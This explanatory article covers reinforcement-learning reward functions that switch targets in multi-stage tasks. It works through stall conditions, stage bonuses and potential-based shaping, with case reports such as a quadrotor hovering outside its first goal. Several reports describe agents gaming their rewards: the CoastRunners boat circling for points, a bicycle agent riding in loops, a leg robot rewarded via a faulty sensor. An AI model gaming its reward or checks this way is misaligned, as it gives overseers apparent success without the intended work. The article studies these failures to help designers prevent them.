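# Reward functions that switch targets in multi-stage tasks, and why agents can get stuck before the second stage

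## Multi-stage tasks, rewards and the change of target

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many tasks have stages that the agent must complete in a fixed order. A robot arm must reach an object before it can carry it, and a racing drone must fly through one gate before the next. A common reward function for such tasks rewards the agent for being close to its current target and, once it has passed a checkpoint, for being close to the next target. This design can fail if the agent stops just short of the checkpoint and stays there, or if it crosses the checkpoint repeatedly to collect the same reward.

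### States, rewards and returns

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (such as its position and speed, if it is a robot) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in every state. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end such as success, a crash or a time limit.

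Learning algorithms try to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Most of them give later rewards less weight by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later still counts for 37 per cent of its size. With γ = 0.9, it counts for about 0.003 per cent, so the agent effectively ignores it. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onward if it follows a given policy. What a trained agent does at a checkpoint depends more on values than on single rewards. A step that brings a penalty now can still be the best one if it leads to a state of high enough value.

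### A robot that must reach A and then B

Suppose that a robot moves along a straight track, by up to half a metre per step. It starts at 0 m, target A lies at 5 m and target B at 15 m, and the episode lasts a fixed number of steps. The first stage ends when the robot comes within half a metre of A. That condition is the checkpoint, and the reward is:

- before the checkpoint: r = −(distance to A)
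- after the checkpoint: r = −(distance to B)

The target switch happens once. If the robot later rolls back towards its starting point, the reward still refers to B.

Research systems have the same basic structure with more detail. *Prepare to Turn* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot trained to run through a sequence of goals, each with a position and a heading. When the robot is within 10 cm of the current goal's position and 5 degrees of its heading, a counter of goals reached goes up by one and the next goal becomes the current one.

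### Level, progress, bonus and sparse rewards

The reward on the track is a level reward, which depends at every step on the robot's distance from its target. A progress reward depends on the change in that distance since the last step, so a robot standing still gets nothing. A stage bonus is a one-time reward for passing a checkpoint. A sparse reward is given only for finishing the task, for instance 1 on arrival at B and 0 at all other times. The table shows the reward for single steps on the track under each scheme, with a stage bonus of 5 and the stage updated before the program computes the reward.

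| Step | Sparse | Level | Progress | Stage bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 m to 1.5 m short of A | 0 | −1.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Standing still 1.5 m short of A | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| From 1.5 m back to 2 m short of A | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| From 1 m to 0.5 m short of A, passing the checkpoint | 0 | −10.5 | +0.5 | +5 |

In the last row the robot has done what the designer wanted, but its level reward has dropped from −1 to −10.5. The progress reward avoids this drop only because both of its distances are measured to A. If the program subtracted the new distance to B from the old distance to A, the robot would receive a reward of −9.5 for the same step.

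A sparse reward represents the task most faithfully, but it is hard to learn from. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and until the robot happens to reach A and then B, every episode has a return of 0 and the algorithm has no basis for choosing one action over another. Each further stage makes a chance success rarer. Dense rewards vary from step to step, so the agent gets feedback on its progress much sooner. Stage bonuses alone may not be dense enough. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an ablation, a test that removes one component of a method at a time, on robot manipulation. With rewards for stage transitions only, and no measure of progress within a stage, the agent learned considerably later and its results varied a good deal.

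In practice, designers mix the types. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) describes robots that walk to an object, grasp it, lift it and carry it to a goal. The reward terms have weights of 2 for bringing the gripper over the handle, 20 for the grasping pose and 100 for lifting the object. Another term rewards the robot according to the number of the stage it has reached.

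You and colleagues tried two designs. One is a progress reward with a single credit for each goal, scaled so that a three-metre reduction in error pays as much as one completed goal. They measure each change in error against one and the same goal, which keeps the jump at the switch out of the reward. This gave fast runs but more falls. Their other design is a level reward with a memory:

r = (k + ρ) / N

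Here N is the number of goals, k is the number already reached, and ρ is a closeness score that rises from near 0 far from the current goal to 1 at the goal itself. With two goals, the reward just before the first switch is a little under one half, because k is 0 and ρ is nearly 1. Just after the switch, k is 1 and ρ is small, so the reward is a little over one half and has not fallen. Whether a level reward drops at the checkpoint therefore depends on the formula.

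### Why the agent must know the stage

At 3 m on the track, the robot earns −2 if it has not yet been to A and −12 if it has been to A and rolled back. An agent that observes only its position cannot tell these cases apart, so its estimate of the value of that position will be some average of the two. If B were behind the starting point, the correct direction of travel would also differ between the stages, and no policy based on position alone could be right in both.

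Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. A target-switching reward breaks this assumption unless the state includes the stage. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a general way to add it. A reward machine is a small diagram of states and arrows that runs alongside the environment and tracks progress through the task. For the track, it needs one state for "heading for A" and another for "heading for B". A labelling function turns the robot's raw position into simple statements, such as "within half a metre of A", which determine when the machine moves along an arrow. In the definition in *RM-VLM* (2026), each arrow carries a number, which is enough for a stage bonus. A distance reward needs the broader definition in *Reward Machines*, where the machine can supply a whole reward function. With either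 definition, the reward is Markovian once the agent observes both the machine's state and the environment's, so the usual algorithms apply.

The mining example in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) has the same structure, with the reward at the end. An agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then go to a marketplace. Reaching the marketplace earns a reward only if the agent has already been to the other places, which the machine's state records. Such a machine has finitely many states, so it cannot count visits without bound. It can restrict a reward to the first crossing of a checkpoint, because it has to remember only whether a crossing has occurred.

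An agent can know which stage it is in without knowing what comes next. If B is in a different place in every episode and the agent learns B's position only at the switch, the value of crossing is an average over all the places where B might be. You et al. therefore give their policy the next goal along with the current one, so that the robot can prepare its turn before the target changes.

The program also has to identify the stage correctly. When *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* removes the component that detects stages, the reward switches to the carrying stage before the gripper has a secure hold on the object. The agent then often travels to the destination with an empty gripper or drops the object on the way.

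### Stalls and return-seeking loops

A stall is lasting behaviour in which the agent stays short of a checkpoint that it could pass. On the track, the robot halts at 4.4 m and collects −0.6 at every step until time runs out. In a return-seeking loop, the agent repeats a rewarded step because each repetition adds to the return. The track as described has no such loop, but it would have one if the program gave the bonus of 5 every time the robot entered the half-metre zone around A. The robot could then drive out and in again, collecting 5 every two steps. The standard protection against such loops is potential-based shaping, which gives each state a fixed score and computes extra reward from the differences between scores.

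An agent can stall at the checkpoint for two reasons. First, stopping may be the best policy under the reward, because the drop at the checkpoint outweighs everything the agent can earn afterwards at the given discount factor and time limit. In that case, more training reinforces the stall. Second, passing the checkpoint may earn a higher return, but the agent has not yet learned this. The value beyond the checkpoint depends on the agent's policy for the second stage, which is poor early in training. The first few crossings go badly, so the agent estimates a low value there, crosses less often, and gathers too little experience to correct the estimate.

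A designer can often tell these apart by writing a controller by hand that passes the checkpoint and drives to B, then comparing its return with that of the stalled agent under the same reward, discount factor and time limit. If the controller has a higher return, the reward is not the cause of the stall, and the remedy is to improve exploration, for example by starting some episodes beyond the checkpoint. If it has a lower return, the reward is probably the cause, though if the controller is crude, a better way of crossing might still have a higher return than stalling.

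Some robots stop short for a more mundane reason. You et al. found that robots trained with a reward for reaching and holding a single goal could come to rest near it without meeting the formal condition for reaching it. Close to the goal, such a reward is almost flat, so covering the last few centimetres adds very little, and the reward does not take the next goal into account. They loosened the condition so that an almost stationary robot also passes if it is within 50 cm and 60 degrees of the goal.

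### Rewards that change between phases of training

The literature also uses "stage" when the reward function itself changes during training. In a target switch, the function is fixed, and the agent can encounter both targets in one episode. The return adds up the rewards from before and after the checkpoint, so a drop in reward at the checkpoint can deter the agent from crossing it. When the designer replaces the reward function between phases of training, every later episode uses the new one. No return combines rewards from both functions, so the agent gains nothing by delaying the change, but its value estimates may still reflect the old function, which can cause problems.

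Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, use such a change to get past a poor solution. Their reward combines the task with secondary aims such as smooth or energy-saving motion:

r = (1 − w) · task reward + w · secondary reward

An agent that trains on the full reward sum from the start may learn to save energy by standing still. Training therefore starts with w = 0, and w rises gradually to its intended size once the task reward levels off. On four simulated manipulation tasks from the ManiSkill3 benchmark, with a final w of 0.25, average success rose from 62.1 to 97.6 per cent. For a simulated mobile robot, it rose from 52.4 to 65.8 per cent.

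In the manipulation tasks the average full reward also rose, from 0.282 to 0.349. Agents trained on the full reward throughout had therefore failed to learn a policy that scored higher on that same reward. In other environments the problem appears to be the reward itself, because the ordinary method sometimes earned more than the two-phase one, mostly by collecting the secondary rewards without learning the task. At w = 0.75, success on the manipulation tasks fell to nearly zero with or without the two-phase method. Freitag and colleagues also cite an earlier study of autonomous trucks by Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2025) that found a three-stage reward curriculum largely ineffective.

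Raising w at once or over 200,000 steps made little difference, though slower changes did slightly better. Freitag and colleagues had expected this, because the task reward remains part of the full reward, so the two phases reward some of the same behavior. Rewards for reaching A and for reaching B have no such overlap, so the finding does not apply to them.

*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward that suits a skilled agent can be too sparse for a beginner, while a dense reward that helps a beginner can mislead the agent later. It compares three ways to switch rewards on FrankaCabinet, a simulated task for a robot arm. A hard switch replaces the old reward with the new one. A shaped switch adds a potential-based term built from the old critic, the network that estimates values. A critic reset keeps the policy but restarts the critic from scratch. The table gives mean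 success at the end of training over eight runs.

| Change of reward after | Hard switch | Shaped switch | Critic reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs | 0.120 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| 500 epochs | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 epochs | 0.078 | 0.127 | 0.147 |

The hard switch does best when the change is early and worst when it is late. The critic reset does well when the change is later, but it produces the largest swings in the critic at all three switch times. Wu and colleagues recommend the hard switch as a default, partly because its final success in a separate summary is 0.163, compared with 0.142 for the critic reset. But in that summary the reset came after 500 epochs and the hard switch after 50, so the comparison mixes the effect of the method with that of its timing. Results also vary widely between runs under nominally the same setting. A hard switch after 50 epochs reaches a mean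 peak success of 0.389 in the main comparison and 0.185 in the experiment behind the table.

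## Case reports: agents that stopped short or went round in circles

Most published accounts of stalls and return-seeking loops are short. A developer mentions an agent's odd behavior, names the reward term responsible and describes the fix. The most detailed account of a stall comes from a student project on simulated drones at the University of Southern California.

### A quadrotor that hovered outside its first goal

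In *Quadrotor Path Following in Simulation*, Puente, Aliesa and colleagues tried to make a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, fly through a series of goal points. The project is undated but cites a paper from March 2019, so it dates from then or later. It builds on work by Molchanov and colleagues at their university's Robotic Embedded Systems Laboratory (RESL), who had trained a neural network to keep a quadrotor hovering at one point. The laboratory's reward function penalised distance from that point, crashes, control effort, tilting, spinning and abrupt changes in thrust.

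The team kept the laboratory's simulator and its most successful learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps. They added support for several goals and tried different rewards, which they describe in *Reward Shaping*.

The team's first reward function subtracted only the distance to the first goal until the drone came within a set radius of that goal. From then on, it also subtracted twice the distance to the second goal. The team chose the factor of two so that moving on would matter more than staying at the first goal. The drone learned to stop just outside the radius. The team then removed the first goal's distance from the reward once the drone had reached that goal, but the drone again hovered outside the radius.

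The third design added a constant penalty for every goal the drone had not reached. When the drone reached a goal, the program removed that goal's penalty and began to subtract the distance to the next one. With this reward, the drone reached the second goal.

The table compares the reward per step under the three designs on the track from the previous section, with A at 5 m and B at 15 m. The third design subtracts a constant, assumed here to be 12, at each step until the robot reaches A.

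| Design | Waiting at 4.4 m, outside the checkpoint | At 4.5 m, just past the checkpoint | Standing at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add twice the distance to B | −0.6 | −21.5 | −10 |
| Only the current target counts | −0.6 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Constant penalty until A is reached | −12.6 | −10.5 | 0 |

In the first design, the robot still loses 10 per step at B, because it is 10 m from A and the reward still penalizes that distance. It loses only 0.6 per step by waiting outside the checkpoint, so crossing never gives a higher return, however long the episode lasts, and more training could not have fixed the stall. The factor of two also makes the drop in reward at the checkpoint larger.

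Under the second design, a robot that reaches B no longer loses anything, so crossing can be the better policy if the episode is long enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1. *Reward Shaping* gives neither value for the drone. The second stall may therefore have been the best policy under the reward, or the drone may have had too little experience of flying beyond the first goal to learn that crossing was better.

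On the track, the third design with a constant of 5 would still let the reward fall at the checkpoint, from −5.6 to −10.5. To remove the drop, the constant has to be about as large as the distance between the two targets. The formula that You and colleagues used for their four-legged robot has a similar effect.

### The quadrotor project's other rewards

Puente and colleagues also tried to do without a switch. In one design, the loss for each goal was the drone's current distance d multiplied by m, the smallest distance to that goal it had achieved so far:

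loss = m · d

A drone that is 2 metres from a goal and has never been closer has a loss of 4. If it has already come as close as half a metre and then moved back to 2 metres, its loss is 1. The first goal therefore matters less as the drone approaches it, and moving away adds less to the loss. However, the average reward was very noisy, and training did not converge even after a long time. The team blamed the nonlinearity introduced by m, the drone's closest distance to the goal so far.

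A simpler version used m as the loss, so the drone's loss for a goal could never rise. This drone reached both goals, but inefficiently. In both versions the reward depends on the drone's past as well as its present position, so it is not Markovian unless the agent also observes m. This could have contributed to the noise, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the simpler version worked better despite having the same property.

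Another design added a term for the drone's speed towards the next goal, to favour fast routes. *Reward Shaping* reports only that this design was unsuccessful.

The last changes concerned the drone's orientation. The drone kept righting itself, which prevented it from flying efficiently, since a quadrotor has to tilt to move sideways. Reducing the penalty for tilting or removing it partway through training made little difference. The team then rewarded the drone for pointing its vertical axis at the next goal. It slowly learned to do this for the first goal but had trouble aligning itself with the second.

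The team first suspected another drop in reward at the checkpoint, because the angle to the second goal entered the reward as soon as the drone reached the first. They applied a penalty of π, the largest possible angle in radians, until the drone reached the first goal. The drone still could not align itself well after 3,000 training iterations, and the team thought longer training might help.

The second stage remained difficult even though a penalty of π should have cancelled any drop in reward caused by the angle. Removing a drop in reward does not teach an agent the skill that the next stage requires, so the drone may not have learned the required turn. The orientation term may also have conflicted with flying, because a quadrotor's rotors no longer hold it up when its axis points horizontally at a goal.

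The finished controller followed a square, the diagonal of a square and an up-and-down path in simulation. The team had not tried it on a real drone.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

The best-known return-seeking loop comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's (1998) *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and passes credit for a reward back to the actions that preceded it. The agent had to balance and steer towards the goal at the same time, because it could not reach the goal if the bicycle fell over.

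In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues report that an agent riding a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards the goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting this reward repeatedly. This can happen only if the agent loses less reward riding away from the goal than it gains riding towards it. Suppose that the goal is far off, the agent rides in a circle 40 m across, and each metre of approach adds 1 to its reward. It then gains about 40 on the half of each lap that approaches the goal. If it loses nothing on the other half, it gains about 40 per lap without ending up any closer to the goal. If each metre of retreat subtracts 1, the total for the lap is zero.

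*Shaping*, a set of lecture slides by Parr (2024), gives a different version, in which the extra reward is for balancing. The agent may then ride in circles because it earns reward for every moment it stays upright, while turning towards the goal risks a fall. Parr presents this as something that may happen, whereas Harutyunyan and colleagues describe what the 1998 agent did, so theirs is the better guide to the original case. Both mechanisms are possible, but they need different fixes. A designer can stop the first by making the penalty for moving away from the goal equal to the reward for moving towards it. That would not help with the second, because the agent earns the balancing reward on any path.

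*Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later showed that an agent can learn to steer a bicycle along set courses (full circles, slaloms and lane changes) at speeds of up to 7 metres per second. Its method includes curriculum learning, in which an agent trains on a planned sequence of tasks, usually from easy to hard.

Parr's second example is a soccer robot, which Ng, Harada and Russell cited in their 1999 paper on reward shaping. The natural reward is for scoring, but goals are rare, so the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates" beside the ball, touching it repeatedly and never trying to score, because the total reward for touching the ball exceeds the reward for a goal. In principle the designer could make the touching reward small enough to prevent this, but Parr notes that the right balance is hard to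 find.

Getting the ball is the checkpoint, and scoring is the second stage. Much like the quadrotor, the soccer robot stays near its checkpoint and does not finish the task, but it does so because each touch of the ball earns a reward, whereas the quadrotor avoided its checkpoint because crossing it lowered the reward.

### The puck and the boat race

The same problem can arise when a robot has to pick something up. Van Vliet's 2010 master's thesis at TU Delft, *Accelerating flat reinforcement learning on a robot by using subgoals*, discusses a 1994 experiment by Matarić in which a robot had to grasp a puck and drop it at its home position. A reward for grasping helped the robot learn faster, but Van Vliet points out that such a robot could grasp and drop the puck repeatedly, collecting the reward each time.

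Matarić's reward guarded against this loop with a penalty for dropping the puck away from home, though retellings can easily turn the loop into something that happened. Van Vliet cites Randløv's 2001 doctoral thesis for an agent that actually behaved this way. He adds that a suitable penalty is not always so easy to find. One alternative he mentions is a state variable that records which subgoal the robot has reached, which is the same information that a reward machine stores.

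Van Vliet's own experiments ran into a simpler difficulty at checkpoints. He trained one leg of a small humanoid robot, Leo, to step onto a platform through intermediate positions. At each one, the toe had to enter a 10 by 10 mm square. The real leg often shook when it had almost reached a square, which van Vliet attributed to sensor noise and play in the gears. It learned more slowly than the simulated leg and performed worse at the end. The square was small compared with the precision of the hardware, though the reward gave the leg no reason to stay outside it.

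The sensors also caused false successes. The episode was supposed to end when both the toe and the heel touched the platform, but the toe sensor got stuck several times, and the robot received a reward for kicking its own behind. Van Vliet excluded runs with hardware faults from his results. An agent can exploit a faulty checkpoint as readily as a badly chosen bonus, and a designer who looks only at the return will see this as an improvement.

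The most widely known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game on which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI trained an agent. They described the result in 2016 in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles to keep hitting them. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and did not finish the race, but it scored more points than it could have by completing the course. The targets resemble stage bonuses that the agent can earn more than once.

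All of these loops occur because the agent can return to where it started with a net gain in reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping prevents the extra reward it adds from producing such a gain.

### A transport robot that hurried to its goal

An agent can also exploit the reward for the final target by reaching it too soon. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot called AIREC to carry objects and people. In one simulated task, it lifts a ball into a box. In two others, it lifts a jointed model of a person from a bed into a wheelchair.

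At first, the robot received a reward at every time step for how precisely it had placed the load. It raced to the goal, where it could collect this reward for longer, and its placement became less precise. For example, an episode in the ball task lasts 300 steps (10 seconds at 30 decisions per second). Suppose that perfect placement earns 1 per step. A robot that arrives after 100 steps and places the ball with a score of 0.8 collects 0.8 for each of the remaining 200 steps, or 160 in total. A careful robot that takes 200 steps and scores 1 collects only 100. These totals exclude discounting and anything the robot earns on the way.

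Miller and colleagues replaced the level of the score u with its change since the last step:

r = u(now) − u(one step earlier)

These rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one, because all the intermediate scores cancel. If both robots start from a score near 0, the hasty one now earns 0.8 and the careful one earns 1. The cancellation is exact only without discounting. Miller and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so an early improvement counted for somewhat more than a late one.

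A related risk arose after the robot had placed the load and had to return to its default posture. Without further protection, it could push the load aside as it withdrew and still collect the reward for resuming that posture. Miller and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that falls towards 0 as the load moves away from its goal. The robot could then earn the second stage's reward only while the first stage's result remained in place. The puck penalty served a similar purpose.

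The team used another gate at the start of the task, where the robot has to pass from reaching for the load to carrying it:

guidance reward = reaching reward + gate · transport reward

Here the gate opens as the robot's arms and hands approach the load. For the human model, it is half open when the largest of the relevant distances is 30 cm. The transport reward is added to the reaching reward, which continues throughout, so AIREC's reward doesn't drop at the change of stage. The quadrotor's reward did drop there, because a large loss replaced a small one. The gate also discouraged throwing. In the ball task, the robot carried the ball when the gate was used, but without the gate it grasped and lifted the ball and then threw it towards the goal.

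Miller and colleagues mention the racing behaviour only in passing and give no figures for it. They document their main comparison better, with five training runs per task. In the more distant wheelchair task, a baseline without the gate and the team's other additions succeeded in one run out of five, and in two of the failed runs the robot launched the simulated person into the air. Because the baseline lacked several components, this result does not show the effect of the gate alone. The comparison also did not test the change from level to progress reward.

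### From single reports to repeated runs

These cases show that both failures occur, and the quadrotor and transport reports also identify a change of reward that ended the unwanted behaviour. The number of reports is not evidence of how often such failures happen, because a developer whose reward works at the first attempt has little reason to write about it. The cases also do not show which algorithms are most prone to failure. The quadrotor and AIREC learned with PPO and the bicycle agent with Sarsa(λ), but nobody compared the two algorithms on the same reward.

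*Reward Shaping* also gives no success rates and does not state how often the team trained the drone with each reward. Two of its designs, both with a drop at the checkpoint, produced the same stall, so the stall is less likely to be an accident. Still, a single training run is weak evidence that one reward is better than another, because results varied widely between runs in the work by Wu and colleagues.

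Harutyunyan and colleagues repeated a version of the bicycle problem, simplified to a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, could move in four directions, and earned a reward for reaching the bottom right. An episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. The agent also received an extra reward of 1 for every move right or down, since those moves generally bring it closer to the goal. Moves left or up carried no penalty.

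An agent that alternates between stepping right and left therefore earns 1 every second step. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, doing this indefinitely is worth about 50. The direct route takes about 40 steps, whose discounted rewards total about 33 before counting the reward at the goal. The loop is therefore better than going straight to the goal unless the goal reward is more than about 26.

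Across 50 independent runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with this extra reward got worse over time as it discovered the loop and stopped pursuing the goal. Harutyunyan and colleagues then converted the same advice into a potential-based form, and the agent learned considerably faster than one that received no extra reward. The advice was therefore useful, and the failure came from how it was added to the reward.

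They also tested a task that has no destination, balancing a pole on a moving cart for as long as possible. The agent got extra reward for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Adding this directly to the task's own reward did less damage than on the grid, because an agent that keeps repeating a rewarded movement also keeps the pole up. It still distorted the task slightly, because a perfectly upright pole earns no extra reward and the agent does better by letting it wobble.

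## Theory: when stopping before the checkpoint earns more than passing it

Stalling before the checkpoint is the best policy if it earns a higher return than passing the checkpoint. For simple reward functions, a designer can calculate both returns by hand before training.

### The stall condition

Suppose that an agent stands just outside a checkpoint and can stay there indefinitely, earning a reward of r at every step. If it never crosses, its return is:

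r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

Let V be the value of crossing, meaning the return the agent can expect from the moment it passes the checkpoint. Stopping short is better than crossing when:

r / (1 − γ) > V

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives r > (1 − γ)V. The right-hand side is the constant reward per step that would be worth as much as everything after the checkpoint. If hovering gives more reward per step than that, the agent's best policy is to stall.

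An agent that hovers for n steps and then crosses has a return of (1 − γⁿ) · r/(1 − γ) + γⁿ · V. This is a weighted average of r/(1 − γ), the return from hovering forever, and V, the return from crossing at once, so it can't exceed both. The best policy is therefore to cross at once or never, and a small change in the reward or the discount factor can change which is better.

The condition applies only if the agent can keep collecting r without triggering the switch. This is not possible in the task file *go to target*, from the dm_control simulation library. A simulated walker earns 1 for every step it spends within a set distance of its target, and after a fixed number of such steps the target can move elsewhere. The reward then drops to 0 if the new target is out of range. Staying out of range to delay the move does not help the walker, because it earns nothing there.

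### A worked example

In a simplified version of the track, target B lies 10 units beyond target A, the robot moves one unit per step, and its reward is minus the distance to its current target. If it hovers just outside the checkpoint, half a unit from A, it earns −0.5 per step. If it crosses to A, its target becomes B, and its next rewards are −10, −9, −8 and so on up to −1, then 0 for as long as it stays at B.

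Without discounting, the total penalty for passing is 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. The penalty for hovering is 0.5 per step, which adds up to 55 after 110 steps. Hovering is therefore better than passing only if fewer than 110 steps remain in the episode.

This break-even point rises steeply with the distance between the targets. If B were 20 units beyond A, passing would add a total penalty of 210, and hovering would be better for up to 420 steps. A tighter checkpoint also makes stalling more attractive, because the robot can wait closer to A. If it could hover a tenth of a unit from A, the break-even point in the original example would rise from 110 steps to 550.

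With discounting and no time limit, hovering is worth −0.5/(1 − γ) and passing is worth −(10 + 9γ + 8γ² + … + γ⁹). The last column of the table shows how much less passing is worth than hovering.

| Discount factor | Hovering for ever | Passing at once | Shortfall of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −5.0 | −41.4 | 36.4 |
| 0.95 | −10.0 | −47.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.98 | −25.0 | −51.8 | 26.8 |
| 0.99 | −50.0 | −53.4 | 3.4 |
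| 0.995 | −100.0 | −54.2 | none |

Stopping and passing earn the same return at a discount factor of about 0.9907. The penalty for passing comes almost entirely within the next ten steps, so discounting barely reduces it. The benefit of passing is that the robot no longer loses 0.5 per step, but most of that benefit comes much later.

The discount factor that matters here is the one the learning algorithm uses, which may differ from the one the designer has in mind. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox distinguishes the task's discount factor from the algorithm's, which developers often lower to make learning more stable. In the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox has seen, the algorithm's discount factor is at most 0.999 and usually no more than 0.99.

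Suppose the robot's episode has 200 steps left and the designer adds up rewards without discounting. Hovering then earns a total of −100 and passing earns −55, so the designer expects the robot to pass. But if the algorithm uses a discount factor of 0.99, hovering earns −43.3 and passing earns −53.4, so the robot stalls.

Comparing whole trajectories can also uncover errors in published work. Knox and colleagues examined nine reward functions for self-driving cars and found that seven gave a higher return for crashing halfway to the destination than for staying parked.

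### Why a robot can stall when passing is better

At a discount factor of 0.995, passing has a discounted return of −54.2 and hovering −100, so the reward favours passing, but the advantage takes a long time to appear. The first step after the switch carries a penalty of 10, 20 times the penalty for a step spent hovering. The robot reaches B ten steps later, but its discounted total does not overtake a hovering robot's until about 156 steps after the crossing.

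An untrained robot also does not drive straight to B. Suppose it drives straight to B after some crossings and lingers around A after the rest, losing 10 at every step. With this discount factor, lingering for ever is worth −2,000. Crossing is then worth more than −100 on average only if the robot lingers after less than about 2.4 per cent of its crossings.

A robot that has rarely seen B will do much worse than that, so it must get through a long period in which crossing lowers its return, even though the intended policy is the best one under the reward.

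### Paying for finished stages

The same problem arises with positive rewards. A common form is 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance to the current target, so the reward is 1 at the target and falls towards 0 far away. A robot hovering half a unit from A earns 0.8 per step, but just after the switch it is 10 units from B and earns about 0.01.

With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering yields a return of 80, while driving straight to B and staying there yields about 91. Hovering is better only if the discount factor is below roughly 0.975 or, without discounting, if 45 or fewer steps remain. Learning to pass the checkpoint may still be hard because the reward is nearly flat far from B. Moving from 10 units away to 9 raises the reward from 0.010 to 0.012, so a robot that has just crossed has little information about which way to go. If the robot stays near A after crossing, its return from crossing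 is about 1 instead of 91.

The designer can remove the drop by paying an extra 1 per step once the robot has finished the first stage:

- before the checkpoint: r = 1/(1 + distance to A²)
- after the checkpoint: r = 1 + 1/(1 + distance to B²)

Crossing now raises the reward from 0.8 to 1.01. Since the closeness term never exceeds 1, every reward in the second stage is higher than every reward in the first. Even a robot that crosses and then stands still has a return of 101, compared with 80 for hovering.

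More generally, crossing cannot lower the return if the lowest reward in the second stage is at least as high as the highest reward in the first. At every later step, a robot that has crossed earns at least as much as one still in the first stage. This holds for any discount factor, time limit and level of skill, including that of a robot that has just started training.

The rule is stricter than necessary, since passing can earn more even with a drop, as it does in the table at 0.995. It also assumes that crossing does not shorten the episode. If a crash ends the episode and a drone is more likely to crash beyond a gate than in front of it, the risk of losing future positive rewards makes crossing less worthwhile.

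Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, build this rule into a reward that a program learns from data. For each stage, they train a classifier to distinguish attempts that got past the stage from attempts that did not. States that resemble those in the more successful attempts receive a higher score. The reward is:

r = k + α · tanh(score)

Here k is the number of the current stage, and tanh maps the score to a value between −1 and 1. Rewards in stage k therefore lie between k − α and k + α. If α is less than one half, the ranges of neighbouring stages cannot overlap. Mu and colleagues set α to one third, which leaves a gap of at least one third between the highest reward in one stage and the lowest in the next.

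In such formulas, the weights determine whether the reward drops at a switch. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* combines a reward of k/K for being in stage k of K with a measure of progress within the stage, which runs from 0 to 1. At a switch, the stage reward rises by 1/K while progress falls from about 1 to about 0. To avoid a drop in the sum, the weight on progress must be no more than 1/K. With five stages and a weight of 1, for example, the reward would fall from 1.2 to 0.4 at the first switch.

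For rewards based on minus the distance, a constant penalty can also make passing the checkpoint earn more than stopping before it. Suppose the robot loses an extra 10 per step until it has reached A. Hovering then earns −10.5 per step, while the first step after crossing earns −10 and later steps earn more. On a straight track, the distance to A plus 10 is the length of the remaining route to B, so the reward is minus that length both before and after the checkpoint. With more targets, the designer would subtract the length of every leg that the robot has not yet begun. The quadrotor team's third design also used a constant penalty for unreached goals.

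The penalty can also make it better for the robot to end the episode early than to reach B. From 5 units before A, the best drive to B earns a total reward of −70 without the penalty and −120 with it, ignoring discounting. If a crash earns −100 and ends the episode, crashing immediately earns more than the best drive once the penalty is added.

### How large a stage bonus must be

A designer can also leave the drop in place and give the agent a one-off bonus for passing the checkpoint. The bonus must exceed what the agent loses by passing instead of stopping, which is about 3.4 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 26.8 at 0.98. A bonus of 5 that works at 0.99 is therefore too small at 0.98.

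Developers may miss this because they usually adjust a reward by trial and error with one algorithm and one set of settings. In a user study that Knox describes, 68 per cent of participants overfitted their reward functions to their training setup, so the functions did worse in other setups.

The figure of 3.4 also holds only if the robot drives perfectly after the switch. A robot that moves at half speed needs 20 steps to reach B, so passing is worth −98.6 at a discount factor of 0.99, and the bonus would have to exceed 48.6. If the robot crosses and then stands still at A, passing is worth −1,000 and the bonus would have to exceed 950. A bonus large enough for a trained robot may therefore do little for an untrained one. A much larger bonus can help the untrained robot, but if the robot can collect it more than once, it may get stuck in a loop of returning for it.

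### Progress rewards and the subtraction error

With a progress reward, hovering before the checkpoint earns 0 and each step from A to B earns 1. Passing the checkpoint therefore gives a higher return, and the reward needs no correction for a drop when the target switches.

The exception is a program that, at the switch, subtracts the distance to B from the distance to A, so crossing earns −9.5 instead of 0.5. This can happen when the program stores the last distance and the target changes before the next subtraction.

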